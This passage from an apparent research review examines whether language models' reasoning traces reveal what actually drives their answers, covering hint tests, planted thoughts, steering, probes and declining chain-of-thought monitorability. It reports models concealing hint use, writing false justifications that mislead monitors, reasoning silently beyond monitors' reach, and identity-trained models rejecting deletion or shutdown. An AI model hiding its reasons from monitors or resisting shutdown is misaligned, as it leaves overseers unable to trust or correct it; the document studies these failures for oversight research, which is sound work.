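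The correlation can't show which explanation is right. If GPT-4.1 learned its opinions about conscious AIs and its idea of how they behave from the same texts, its ratings would match its new preferences under either explanation. Differences between models would be more informative. Chua agreed that most of the preferences were unsurprising, but asked why Claude Opus 4.0 talks less about autonomy than the finetuned GPT-4.1 does. The first reader replied that Claude also gave somewhat different ratings when asked how people should treat a conscious AI. The case for moral reasoning would be stronger if each model's own ratings predicted its preferences better than another model's ratings did.

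The finetuned model was also friendly, unlike the many hostile conscious machines in fiction. Its answers mostly expressed a wish to keep helping people, and they showed more empathy towards people than before finetuning. The first reader's explanation is that the model is still ChatGPT, with ChatGPT's values, and now also believes that it is conscious. Its friendliness is evidence against it playing a stock villain, but it could still be playing a friendly character.

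Chua suggested reversing the experiment by training a model to value the privacy of its reasoning and checking whether it starts to claim that it is conscious. The moral argument runs mainly from consciousness to privacy, since many things are private without being conscious. If the model is instead adopting a role, training it on either trait would bring out the other. A strong effect in the reversed experiment would therefore favour the role explanation.

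### Adding consciousness from the inside

A third way to change what a model says about itself is to alter its internal activity while it runs. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) did this with three small models, Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. They recorded each model's activity on about 2,500 examples, some affirming consciousness and some denying it, and averaged the activity for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's activity. Adding this direction at one layer while the model answers, a technique called steering, makes the model report that it is conscious.

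Steering raised the models' average rating of their own consciousness from 2.3 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. It also changed their answers to 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average answer on whether there is life after death rose from −0.73 to +0.53, close to the American average of +0.61. Answers moved towards the human pattern in all five areas that Kim and colleagues examined, most in the one labelled "Values".

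That label covers only five questions. Four are about self-sacrifice in love, for example whether the respondent agrees that "I would endure all things for the sake of the one I love". The fifth is whether they would accept a relative marrying someone of a different religion. None of the five calls for a verdict on a particular case or concerns AI systems.

The survey results show that an internal change can shift a model's answers about religion and values without any written reasoning. The researchers prompted the model for a single number and read the probability of each option directly from the network, so there was no cited step they could have removed.

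It is less clear that steering changed a belief about consciousness. The examples that affirm consciousness tend to contain "yes" and those that deny it tend to contain "no", so the direction may partly encode agreement. The ratings are some evidence of this. After steering, the models' average rating of how much of a mind something has was between 6.8 and 7.5 for every category, whether they were rating themselves, chatbots, animals, humans, technology such as cars and television sets, or natural things such as mountains and the wind. People give technology an average of 1.9. Kim and colleagues point out that ratings for humans hardly changed, which might suggest that steering is selective, but those ratings were already 7.0 before steering. In the larger Gemma model they fell from 7.7 to 6.8, as one would expect if steering simply pushed answers towards 7.

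A tendency to agree with every statement doesn't fully explain the results. The survey includes both "I'm always optimistic about my future" and "I hardly ever expect things to go my way". A model that agreed with everything would agree with both, yet Kim and colleagues report that steering significantly raised hope and optimism overall. A generally more positive outlook would fit those results and needn't have anything to do with consciousness.

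A better control would be to steer the models and ask questions that have nothing to do with minds and whose correct answers are low. Kim and colleagues wrote questions about physical properties, such as the durability of robots, but used them to study how safety training had changed the model's internal directions, not to test steering. They also found that disabling the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests shifted their answers in the same direction, by a smaller amount, so part of the effect could come from the models becoming less guarded. They say future research still has to test whether a model's view of its own consciousness causes the other changes.

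### Teaching a model what it is

The results of Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, would be hard to explain by a model's tendency to agree or its general concern for itself. They implanted beliefs about personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same individual over time, which has no obvious answer for a language model. They trained five versions of each of five open models and taught each version a different answer to what "I" refers to: its weights, the process currently running, its whole family of models, its objective or its preferences.

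Each version trained on 1,200 short questions and answers about what the model is, what counts as the same individual, and when that individual ends. Hao and Ho excluded any statement of preference, intention or value, and had another model check every question and answer. This avoids a weakness of the personhood experiment, whose universe context includes the moral conclusion along with the claim.

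They then presented each model with proposals to end one of these five things, for instance by deleting every copy of its weights and replacing them with new weights that work equally well. The operator left the decision to the model. The table gives the share of decisions in which the model rejected each proposal, averaged over the five models.

| What the proposal would end | Untrained | Trained to identify with something else | Trained to identify with this |
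|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| Running process | 29% | 7% | 62% |
| Model family | 39% | 58% | 82% |
| Objective | 69% | 62% | 69% |
| Preferences | 97% | 67% | 91% |

Hao and Ho describe the effect as an increase over the untrained models, which they put at 45 points for weights. The table is calculated from their results for the individual models, which show an increase of only 18 points for weights, no increase for objectives and a small decrease for preferences. The 45-point figure is close to the gap between the table's last two columns. The untrained column is also unreliable, because one of the five models, gpt-oss-120b, refused to answer most of these questions before training. It reached a decision on the proposal to delete its weights in only 9 of 64 attempts.

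Comparing the last two columns is more useful because all the trained versions had the same amount of training in the same format but learned to call themselves different things. In every row, the version that identified with the thing under threat defended it more often than the others, though only by about 8 points for objectives. Learning to identify with something else could also make a model more willing to give up the thing under threat. Models that had learned that they were not their weights rejected the deletion of those weights less than half as often as the untrained models did.

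Another test shows more clearly that the details of the belief matter. A maintainer proposes to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to a substitute. The untrained models approved 47% of the time if the substitute was an exact copy and 58% if it was an unrelated model. The versions trained to identify with their weights approved 74% and 18% of the time, respectively. Their training examples defined anything with the same weights as the same individual, so by that definition they would survive as an exact copy. The versions trained to identify with the running process approved only 11% of the time for an exact copy and 5% for an unrelated model. By their definition, they would end in either case.

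A persona that simply valued its own survival wouldn't explain why these two groups responded so differently to an exact copy. The simplest explanation is that the models combined what they had learned about themselves with a preference they already had for not ending. The first reader proposed the same kind of inference for GPT-4.1, and here the training examples did not supply the preference.

These are still choices about the model's own future in invented scenarios, not judgements of right and wrong. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. The models wrote reasoning traces, but Hao and Ho took the decisions from the final answers alone. They did not measure how often a trace cited the implanted definition, or test whether removing it changed the decision.

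There seems to be no comparable experiment yet on free will or on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A model trained to believe that nobody has free will should judge human wrongdoers less harshly, at least if it thinks blame requires free will. This test would be especially useful because those verdicts would be about humans, so neither a wish to protect itself nor playing the role of a conscious machine would be an obvious alternative explanation.

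## How well do reasoning traces report what moved the answer?

A reasoning trace can misreport the cause of a verdict by omission, leaving out something that changed the answer, or by false credit, naming something that made no difference. In the deletion example, a trace that discusses only storage costs omits the cause if the verdict depended on the belief that AI systems are persons. If the verdict instead depended on archiving being cheap, a trace that discusses personhood gives false credit.

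When a trace cites an implanted belief, the worry is false credit, meaning that the belief had no effect on the verdict. Most experiments measure omission, where the trace leaves out something that did affect the answer, because it is easier to set up. A researcher adds a known influence and, if the answer changes, searches the trace for a mention of it. To establish false credit, the researcher has to show that a reason the model gave had no effect. Studies of omission therefore estimate how often a model cites a belief that caused its verdict, but not how often it cites one that didn't, which is the other rate in the Bayes calculation.

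### The hint test

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the standard test of omission in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Researchers add a hint about the answer to the model's prompt, then check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it or some fake metadata that includes an answer key.
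3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. (Some answers would have changed anyway on a second attempt, so careful versions correct for chance.)
4. A second model reads each remaining trace and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models that reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, did so in 39%. Some hints were more troubling than a professor's opinion. In one, the model read that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer. For hints of this sort, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

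The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2%. Often it wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic's example is a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, where the hint points to fish and the trace contains a long argument that fish increases the risk.

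That looks like false credit, since the trace presents the medical argument as the reason but the hint made the model choose fish. But the hint may have worked through the argument, if the model relied on the argument once it had written it. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

The usual hint test isn't designed to measure false credit, because the hint always points to an option the model didn't choose at first. Suppose the model would choose option A every time without a hint, and the hint also points to A. A trace that gives the professor's opinion as the reason for choosing A then credits a hint that wasn't needed. Researchers could count such traces by pointing some hints at the model's original answer.

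### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace can fail the hint test without containing anything false. A network's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, and a few sentences can't describe all of it. In their experiments on three small models, at least 80% of the traces failed the hint test, but many of those passed other tests of whether the written reasoning mattered to the answer.

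They also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 traces per question, kept those that ended in the hinted answer, and estimated the probability that at least one of a given number of traces would name the hint. With the professor hint, the estimate for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, rose to nearly 90% for 16 traces. They think the hint probably influenced the reasoning every time, but that the model only sometimes mentioned it.

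The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that names the hint in one trace out of ten has an 81% chance of naming it at least once in sixteen, regardless of what produced the other traces. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random variation should have raised the estimates by a similar amount for every kind of hint, whereas the small models' estimates barely rose when the hint was metadata or a black square beside the answer. But a model that never names those hints would also show no rise, no matter how many traces it wrote.

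Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, unlike a formatting clue. The claim that AI systems are persons is more like the professor's opinion than a formatting clue, because a model can present it as a respectable reason. Models may therefore omit it less often than they omit metadata, and may also be more likely to cite it when it didn't affect the answer.

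### What newer models do

Anthropic wrote in its documentation that some of its later models had largely stopped using such hints, which would make the test uninformative. But when researchers repeated the test in 2026 on thirty models, including ten Claude models, all thirty still followed wrong hints some of the time. Newer Claude models did so less often than the models of early 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever adopted a user's mistaken opinion but was much more likely to follow code that appeared to leak the grader's answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 mentioned hints fairly often, while the later GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned them and followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates.

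All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of the gap was an artefact, because a model given a correct hint may solve the problem on its second attempt without using the hint, and so have nothing to acknowledge. Excluding questions that a model sometimes got right without help reduced the gap to 19 points. The rest may arise because a model can defend a correct answer on its merits and leave the hint out, whereas it has fewer good arguments for a wrong one.

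If that explanation is right, it should apply to moral verdicts too. A model can easily defend keeping an archived copy of the old assistant without mentioning personhood, so an implanted belief could influence that advice without appearing in the reasoning trace. The belief should appear more often when the verdict is hard to defend without it, for example if the model tells the firm to keep a useless assistant running forever at great expense.

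The exact percentages are less reliable than the comparisons. The 2026 replication could not reproduce the published results for DeepSeek R1, which followed wrong hints much less often than Chen and colleagues had reported and seemed to acknowledge the hints it did follow far more often. Part of the difference came from the judge, since Claude Opus 4.8 found many more acknowledgements in R1's traces than did the older Claude 3 Opus, whose score was close to the original one. Many of the newest models also show users only a summary of their reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may have been in the full trace.

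*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) includes a version of the hint test for moral questions, in which a suggestion in the prompt encourages the model to make an incorrect moral judgement and a second model has to detect that influence from the trace. This is closer to the case of an implanted belief than a science quiz is, but the model can still refer to the suggestion in the prompt. Finetuning stores a belief in the weights, with no text for the model to refer to, and the model might act on that belief without being able to identify it as an influence.

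### Do hard questions force reasoning into the open?

Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, since the model can copy a letter without writing anything down. On a problem too hard to solve internally, the model would have to write out its steps, and a reader could then inspect them. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not difficult enough to require a written trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) is also encouraging. In its tests, models that reasoned longer were easier to monitor, and monitors that read the trace did far better than those that saw only actions and final outputs.

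Two of Anthropic's results seem to count against this reply. Acknowledgement rates were lower on harder questions. Chen and colleagues also trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems to make it rely more on its trace. Its acknowledgement rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Neither result settles the matter, because a hint is an easy shortcut however hard the question is. A fair test would need an influence that the model can use only by working through several steps.

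A more serious difficulty is that models can solve increasingly hard problems without written reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They measured each model's ability by how long a person would need for tasks the model gets right half the time without written reasoning. This time had doubled roughly every year for six years, reaching just over 3 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Their median forecast was that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

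That forecast already looks too cautious. On 2 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These figures cover only mathematics, while Gould and colleagues' cover many kinds of task, so the two aren't directly comparable, but both are rising.

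OpenAI's researchers found the same trend across models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that they attribute it to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as greater ability.

Reasoning from personhood to a verdict about deletion takes a single step from two premises, which is much easier than solving any of these problems. A current model can almost certainly take that step without writing it down, so there is little reason to expect an implanted belief to appear in the trace whenever it affects a verdict.

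A more complicated moral question wouldn't necessarily make the reasoning trace a better report of what moved the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an answer from which steps it took to reach it. A dilemma involving many people and several AI systems might force a model to list everyone's interests in writing. The list would show steps in the reasoning, but might not show why the model gave the AI systems' interests as much weight as it did.

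### Planting a reason in the trace

A sentence in a reasoning trace may influence a model even if the model could do without it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* tests this with a method called Thought Injection. The researchers asked three open models for fifty ranked lists, each with one item that almost always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted a thought into the model's reasoning trace telling it to leave that item out, and let the model continue as if it had written the thought itself.

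Without a planted thought, all three models included the expected item in more than 99% of their lists. Some of the planted thoughts gave a hateful reason for leaving it out, such as that Einstein is human and the model hates humans, while others gave a milder one, such as that propagandists have misused his name. The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item. They counted an answer as an acknowledgement only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

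| Model | Item still listed (hateful reason) | Reason acknowledged (hateful) | Item still listed (mild reason) | Reason acknowledged (mild) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 5% | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 18% | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

The planted thoughts had a large effect, so a written reason can change an answer even when that reason didn't come from the model's training. The reasons a model writes for itself may not all have such an effect, because the planted thoughts were direct orders to omit something, while "AI systems are persons" is a claim that the model still has to connect to a verdict.

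When the models didn't acknowledge the planted thought, they usually gave another reason, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists or that they wanted to cover a range of fields. These are much clearer examples of false credit than the argument about fish, because the same reasons were available to the models in the ordinary runs and they still listed Einstein.

The false reasons came in reply to a later question, though, and the original trace contained the real one. If the firm asks the model afterwards why it advised against deletion, the model writes a new explanation after the verdict. The experiment is a strong reason to distrust such replies, but much weaker evidence against a reason the model wrote in its trace before answering.

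The low rates also don't show that the models were unable to report the cause. Qwen3-235B acknowledged the mild reasons in 71% of cases and the hateful ones in only 18%. Chatbots learn in training to avoid hateful statements, which may be enough to explain the difference. An argument from personhood is not hateful, so the rates for mild reasons are the better guide to how often a model would acknowledge one.

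Some of those rates may also be too low. The researchers say they asked the follow-up question when the item had disappeared from the list, but they count 30,000 follow-up answers, which equals the total number of runs with a planted thought, including those where the item stayed on the list. DeepSeek-R1 kept the expected item in 44% of the runs with a mild reason, so it had no omission to explain in those runs. If none of them counted as acknowledgements, its acknowledgement rate among the lists that did change would be about 63% instead of 35%. With hateful reasons, the same correction would raise its rate only from 5% to about 7%.

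The researchers also put the same instruction in different places. The model attributed it to the user when it was in the user's prompt, but treated it as its own decision when it was in the trace. Sutradhar and Roger's finetuned models likewise stopped naming the prompt as the source of a planted fact. In both experiments, where the model said an idea came from depended on how the researchers had supplied it, so a model calling an implanted belief its own view is little evidence of the belief's origin.

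False reasons can be persuasive. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning trace. Plausible justifications in the traces may have misled it, but OpenAI didn't explain the result or say how many records the comparison used. OpenAI had found the opposite in 2025, when reading the trace helped monitors a great deal.

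### From disclosure rates to a cited belief

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time. Nobody has measured how often models cite the implanted beliefs that cause their verdicts, so using 25% for that rate is a guess. If a belief has a 50% chance of having caused a verdict, a trace that never mentions it lowers that chance to 43%, or by less if the model sometimes cites the belief when it didn't cause the verdict. The omission is weak evidence because a model with this rate usually leaves the belief out even when it caused the verdict. At Qwen3-235B's 71% rate for mild reasons, the omission could lower the chance to 22%.

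With the same 25% disclosure rate, a citation can be strong or weak evidence that the belief caused the verdict, depending on how often the model cites the belief in verdicts it did not cause. If the model does so in only 1% of those verdicts, a citation raises the probability that the belief was the cause from 50% to 96%. If it does so in 20% of them, the probability rises only to 56%. A model can therefore often fail to disclose its reasons and still be right almost every time it cites the belief. The 20% case is a realistic danger for implanted beliefs, given the stray mentions that Slocum and colleagues found.

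## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

A model processes the whole question before it writes the first word of its trace. If it already leans towards "wrong" at that point, a later sentence about persons can't have caused that leaning. Researchers look for such early answers with probes, simple classifiers that they train to predict something about a model from its internal activity.

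In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built the simplest kind of probe. They gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four sets of yes-or-no questions, about anachronisms, logical deductions, the plausibility of sentences about sport, and whether an action is appropriate. The last set is the closest to moral verdicts. Its questions come from the Social Chemistry dataset and cover actions such as "telling on people".

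1. Each prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers record the model's activity at the final colon, when it has read everything and written nothing.
2. They let the model reason and answer, then sort 500 of these recordings by the answer that followed.
3. As Kim and colleagues did for consciousness, they subtract one group's average activity from the other's, which gives a direction from "no" to "yes".
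4. On 500 new questions, they check how closely the activity at the colon lines up with that direction.

The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The score was at least 0.99 in all five models on Social Chemistry, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning raised accuracy by up to 24 points on deduction and by less than 3 on Social Chemistry, so the probe did best where the models had least need to reason in writing.

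### From prediction to cause

A probe can predict a model's answer before the model has reached it. Anyone who reads a question about whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate can guess the answer from its wording, and a probe could detect the same clue in the model's activity.

Even information that a model needs may be readable at a place where changing it has little effect. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Probes could detect from the model's activity whether a column needed a carried 1. Dalton then replaced some of that activity with activity from a problem that needed the opposite carry. In 64 controlled pairs, the model never gave the answer that the changed carry should have produced. The model may store the carry more widely than the replacement reached, but the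 probe results alone would not have shown that the replacement would fail.

Cox and colleagues tested this more directly by steering the model, adding the "yes" or "no" direction to its activity while it wrote. If the direction only correlated with the answer and didn't influence it, adding it should change no more answers than adding a random direction of equal strength. It changed many more in most combinations of model and task. Strong steering in random directions changed up to about half the answers, as we would expect if the model were reduced to guessing.

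When steering changed the answer, the reasoning often changed too. One steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him seem plausible. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called that same statement implausible. A second language model checked whether each reasoning trace's premises were true and whether its conclusion followed. In a random sample of 200 traces, 47 reached the steered answer through a false premise, 40 drew a conclusion that didn't follow from true premises, and 108 had both faults. That so many had both faults suggests that some of the steering simply damaged the model's reasoning.

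Cox and colleagues kept applying the push while the model stated its answer, so they acknowledge that some flips may come from a direct push on the final "yes" or "no". The invented premises also don't show that the written reasoning had no effect. The push may have led the model to write that Messi plays basketball, and that sentence may then have led it to the answer. The limes case is better evidence that the push bypassed the written reasoning, but a direct push on the last word would explain it equally well.

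They also tried the method on GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. The probe did worse on this model for everything except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. They suspect that such models work out more of the answer in the reasoning trace.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Steering did work on two other models trained to reason, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether these models would call a software tool in response to a request. Before either model wrote its first word of reasoning, a probe predicted its decision with a score above 0.9 on both sets of test questions.

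Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. Among the strongest pushes, GLM had both the lowest flip rate, 11% when pushed away from tools on one test, and the highest, 79% when pushed towards them on the other. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the flips.

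In one example, a user says "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replies that it can't play songs. When it is steered towards using a tool, its reasoning includes the same mismatch but concludes that the correct action must be to set the volume to 100, and it does so. Two language-model judges agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen's flips towards tool use on one test. In 53 of them, the trace contained invented facts or wishes that the user had not expressed. In the other 5, the trace mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it.

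Some decisions survived the push, occasionally after a much longer trace. But written reasoning didn't generally make Qwen's decisions harder to change. On the same test, the strongest push towards tools flipped 62% of decisions with reasoning switched on and 29% with it off. This may be because the model can generate arguments for the new decision in the trace, or because the push acts on every word and a trace adds words. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout the reading and the writing, so their experiment, like the one on Messi and limes, can't separate an early decision from later pressure.

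### How often does the answer change along the way?

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model after each sentence of its reasoning and asked for its answer. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases, and that it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

These averages combine tasks with very different results. After filtering out brief fluctuations, Datta and colleagues found that the choice of tool changed in about 1% of traces, multiple-choice answers in 33%, search queries in 37%, and numerical answers to mathematics problems in more than three-quarters. Tool use, which the steering experiment tested, is therefore one of the tasks most likely to show early decisions. A verdict on deleting an old assistant is probably more like choosing a tool than solving a mathematics problem,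 since there are few options and the argument from personhood is short.

An answer that never changes doesn't prove that the trace had no effect. The model might have changed its answer if the trace had left a doubt unresolved.

### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

If the trace produced the answer, we might expect traces that lead to opposite answers to look different. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested this with factual questions and documents that contradicted the correct answer. The study gave eight models (some were the same model with its reasoning mode on and off) each document under different instructions. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one instruction and kept the correct answer under another.

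To compare the two traces, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and used a small separate model to turn each trace into a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Traces for opposite answers scored 0.784 on average, which is 96% of the 0.817 average for traces with the same answer. Traces from the same model about different questions scored 0.140.

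One pair of traces concerns Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. Both describe him as a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and teaches guitar. One then suggests there might be another Tsutomu Seki who is a politician, while the other rejects the document.

The 96% figure is easy to read too much into, because the measure mostly reflects what a text is about. Two traces about deleting the customer-service assistant could share four sentences on storage costs and customers, and differ only in whether they include "AI systems are persons". They would score as very similar even if that sentence decided the verdict. The result shows that most of a trace can stay the same when the answer flips, so a trace's general thoroughness is a poor basis for judging it. But the result can't show that the part that changed had no effect on the verdict.

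GPT-4o was an exception, since its reasoning changed noticeably with its answer, although this rests on only 12 pairs. In the models that expose their internal reasoning, that reasoning differed more between opposite answers than the explanation they gave the user did.

### A readable answer may not be final

On harder questions, probes often show the answer forming as the model writes. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a second language model that read the trace and reported whether the trace had reached an answer. The paper measured the average gap between the rates at which the two improved over the trace. A gap near zero means the internal answer and the visible reasoning advance together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on questions that mainly require recall and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 on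 the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions.

Boppana and colleagues also found that on the recall questions, the answer was readable earlier in larger models. A large model may therefore settle a one-step moral inference early, even if a small one has to write it down.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) examined only traces that clearly improved the model's answer. In these, a single sentence typically took the model from no firm answer to its final one, on average around the middle of the trace. A sentence about personhood could have the same effect in a moral trace, but the problems in this study were in mathematics, logic and science.

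A model's early answer can also change during reasoning. Olmo could often give the correct sum before writing anything, but Dalton found that by halfway through the trace, at most 19% of runs in any condition had reached a correct answer and kept it from then on.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be there to be washed. Jo then used an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. In five of the six "drive" runs tested, the oracle's output just before the recommendation was "walk". Either the model changed its answer at the last moment, or the oracle was detecting the question's bias towards "walk" rather than the model's decision, and six runs are too few to tell which.

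There is little evidence on moral verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five leading models with their reasoning mode on and off (for Gemini, "off" meant minimal reasoning). The verdict changed in 1% to 9% of scenarios, and the ethical theory that the model named as its basis changed in 9% to 19%. This is roughly what we would expect if the models settled their verdicts early and chose a justification afterwards. Some of this change is noise, though, because repeated runs in the same mode disagreed on the verdict in up to 7 scenarios and on the theory in 4 to 22. The test was also weak for some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote only 33 tokens of reasoning on average, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

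Reasoning may matter more in difficult cases. On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed without reasoning, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning on. Madur treats this as suggestive because the result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

### An early verdict and an idle belief

If a probe shows that the trained model already leans towards "wrong" before it writes anything about the assistant, that is evidence that writing the sentence about persons didn't cause the verdict. The implanted belief could still be the cause, since it could produce the lean as soon as the model reads that the firm wants to delete an AI system. The model would then be correct to cite the belief, even though writing the sentence had no effect on the verdict.

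A belief is idle if the verdict would have been the same without it. Testing this requires finding out what shaped the early verdict, not only how early it formed. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, did this for hints. They ran three small models on the same questions with and without a hint, and labelled each case by whether the hint had changed the answer. They removed traces that mentioned the hint and trained probes to predict the label from the model's activity before it wrote anything. The probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole trace. A hint's influence can therefore be detected before the model writes any reasoning.

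Nobody seems to have done the same for an implanted belief. The experiment would need the original model, a copy trained on the claim that AI systems are persons, and a second copy trained on documents in the same style without the claim. Researchers would ask all three the same questions about deleting AI systems and probe each for a leaning towards "wrong" just before the reasoning trace begins.

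| Untrained model | Trained on the claim | Trained on the style only | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lean | Leans to "wrong" | No lean | The belief shaped the verdict before the trace began |
| No lean | Leans to "wrong" | Leans to "wrong" | The style or persona shaped it |
| Leans to "wrong" | Leans equally | Leans equally | The belief is idle, if the final verdicts also match |
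| No lean | No lean | No lean | Any difference in the final verdicts arises during writing, perhaps through the cited step |

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) points out that a component that changes a model's moral answer might respond to moral content, to any judgement of conduct (including rudeness or imprudence), or just to a particular word. The probe's training questions should therefore vary these separately, or the probe may only detect the word "delete". Each model also needs its own probe, because finetuning on narrow material can shift a model's activity towards the implanted subject even on unrelated text, and a probe trained on the model before finetuning could mistake that shift for a verdict.

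Even a clean result would show only that the belief predicts the early verdict. To test whether the belief causes the final verdict, researchers could use activation patching. They would copy the trained model's activity into the untrained twin while the twin reads the question, then let the twin reason and answer without further interference. Because the patching stops before the trace begins, it avoids the continuous intervention that makes the steering results hard to interpret. Copying activity from the style-trained twin instead would show how much of any change comes from style. Copying the trained model's activity on a question about deleting an old spreadsheet would show how much comes from mixing two models.

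If the untrained twin now condemns the deletion more often, researchers should repeat the test while keeping the claim about persons out of its trace. If the increase remains, the belief can affect the verdict without the written claim. If it disappears, the early activity worked by leading the model to write the claim, and both the belief and the claim helped cause the verdict. We would learn much less from a failed patch, as Dalton's experiment with carried ones shows.

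## Do a model's stated moral reasons affect its moral verdicts?

Psychologists suspected people of rationalising their moral verdicts long before the question arose for language models. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that quick intuitions usually cause moral judgements and that reasoning follows, mostly to persuade other people. He describes a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people say at once that this was wrong and then look for reasons. They suggest inbreeding or emotional damage, remember that the story rules these out, and often end by saying that they just know it is wrong. Haidt compares the reasoner to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. Much of his evidence comes from outside moral psychology, and he presents the theory as plausible,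 not established.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found that people gave reasons that could not have produced their answers. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip came off and exposed the opposite statements. The ratings stayed on the page, so someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail now seemed to have agreed that they should. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

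69% of the participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. People with strong opinions noticed more often, but even at the ends of the scale 31% of the reversals went unnoticed. This is direct evidence of false credit, which hint tests on models rarely provide, but it doesn't show that people's reasons have no effect when nobody has tampered with their answers. The participants also gave their reasons after answering, so the experiment is more like asking a model to explain itself afterwards than like reading its trace.

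### Giving a model someone else's reasoning

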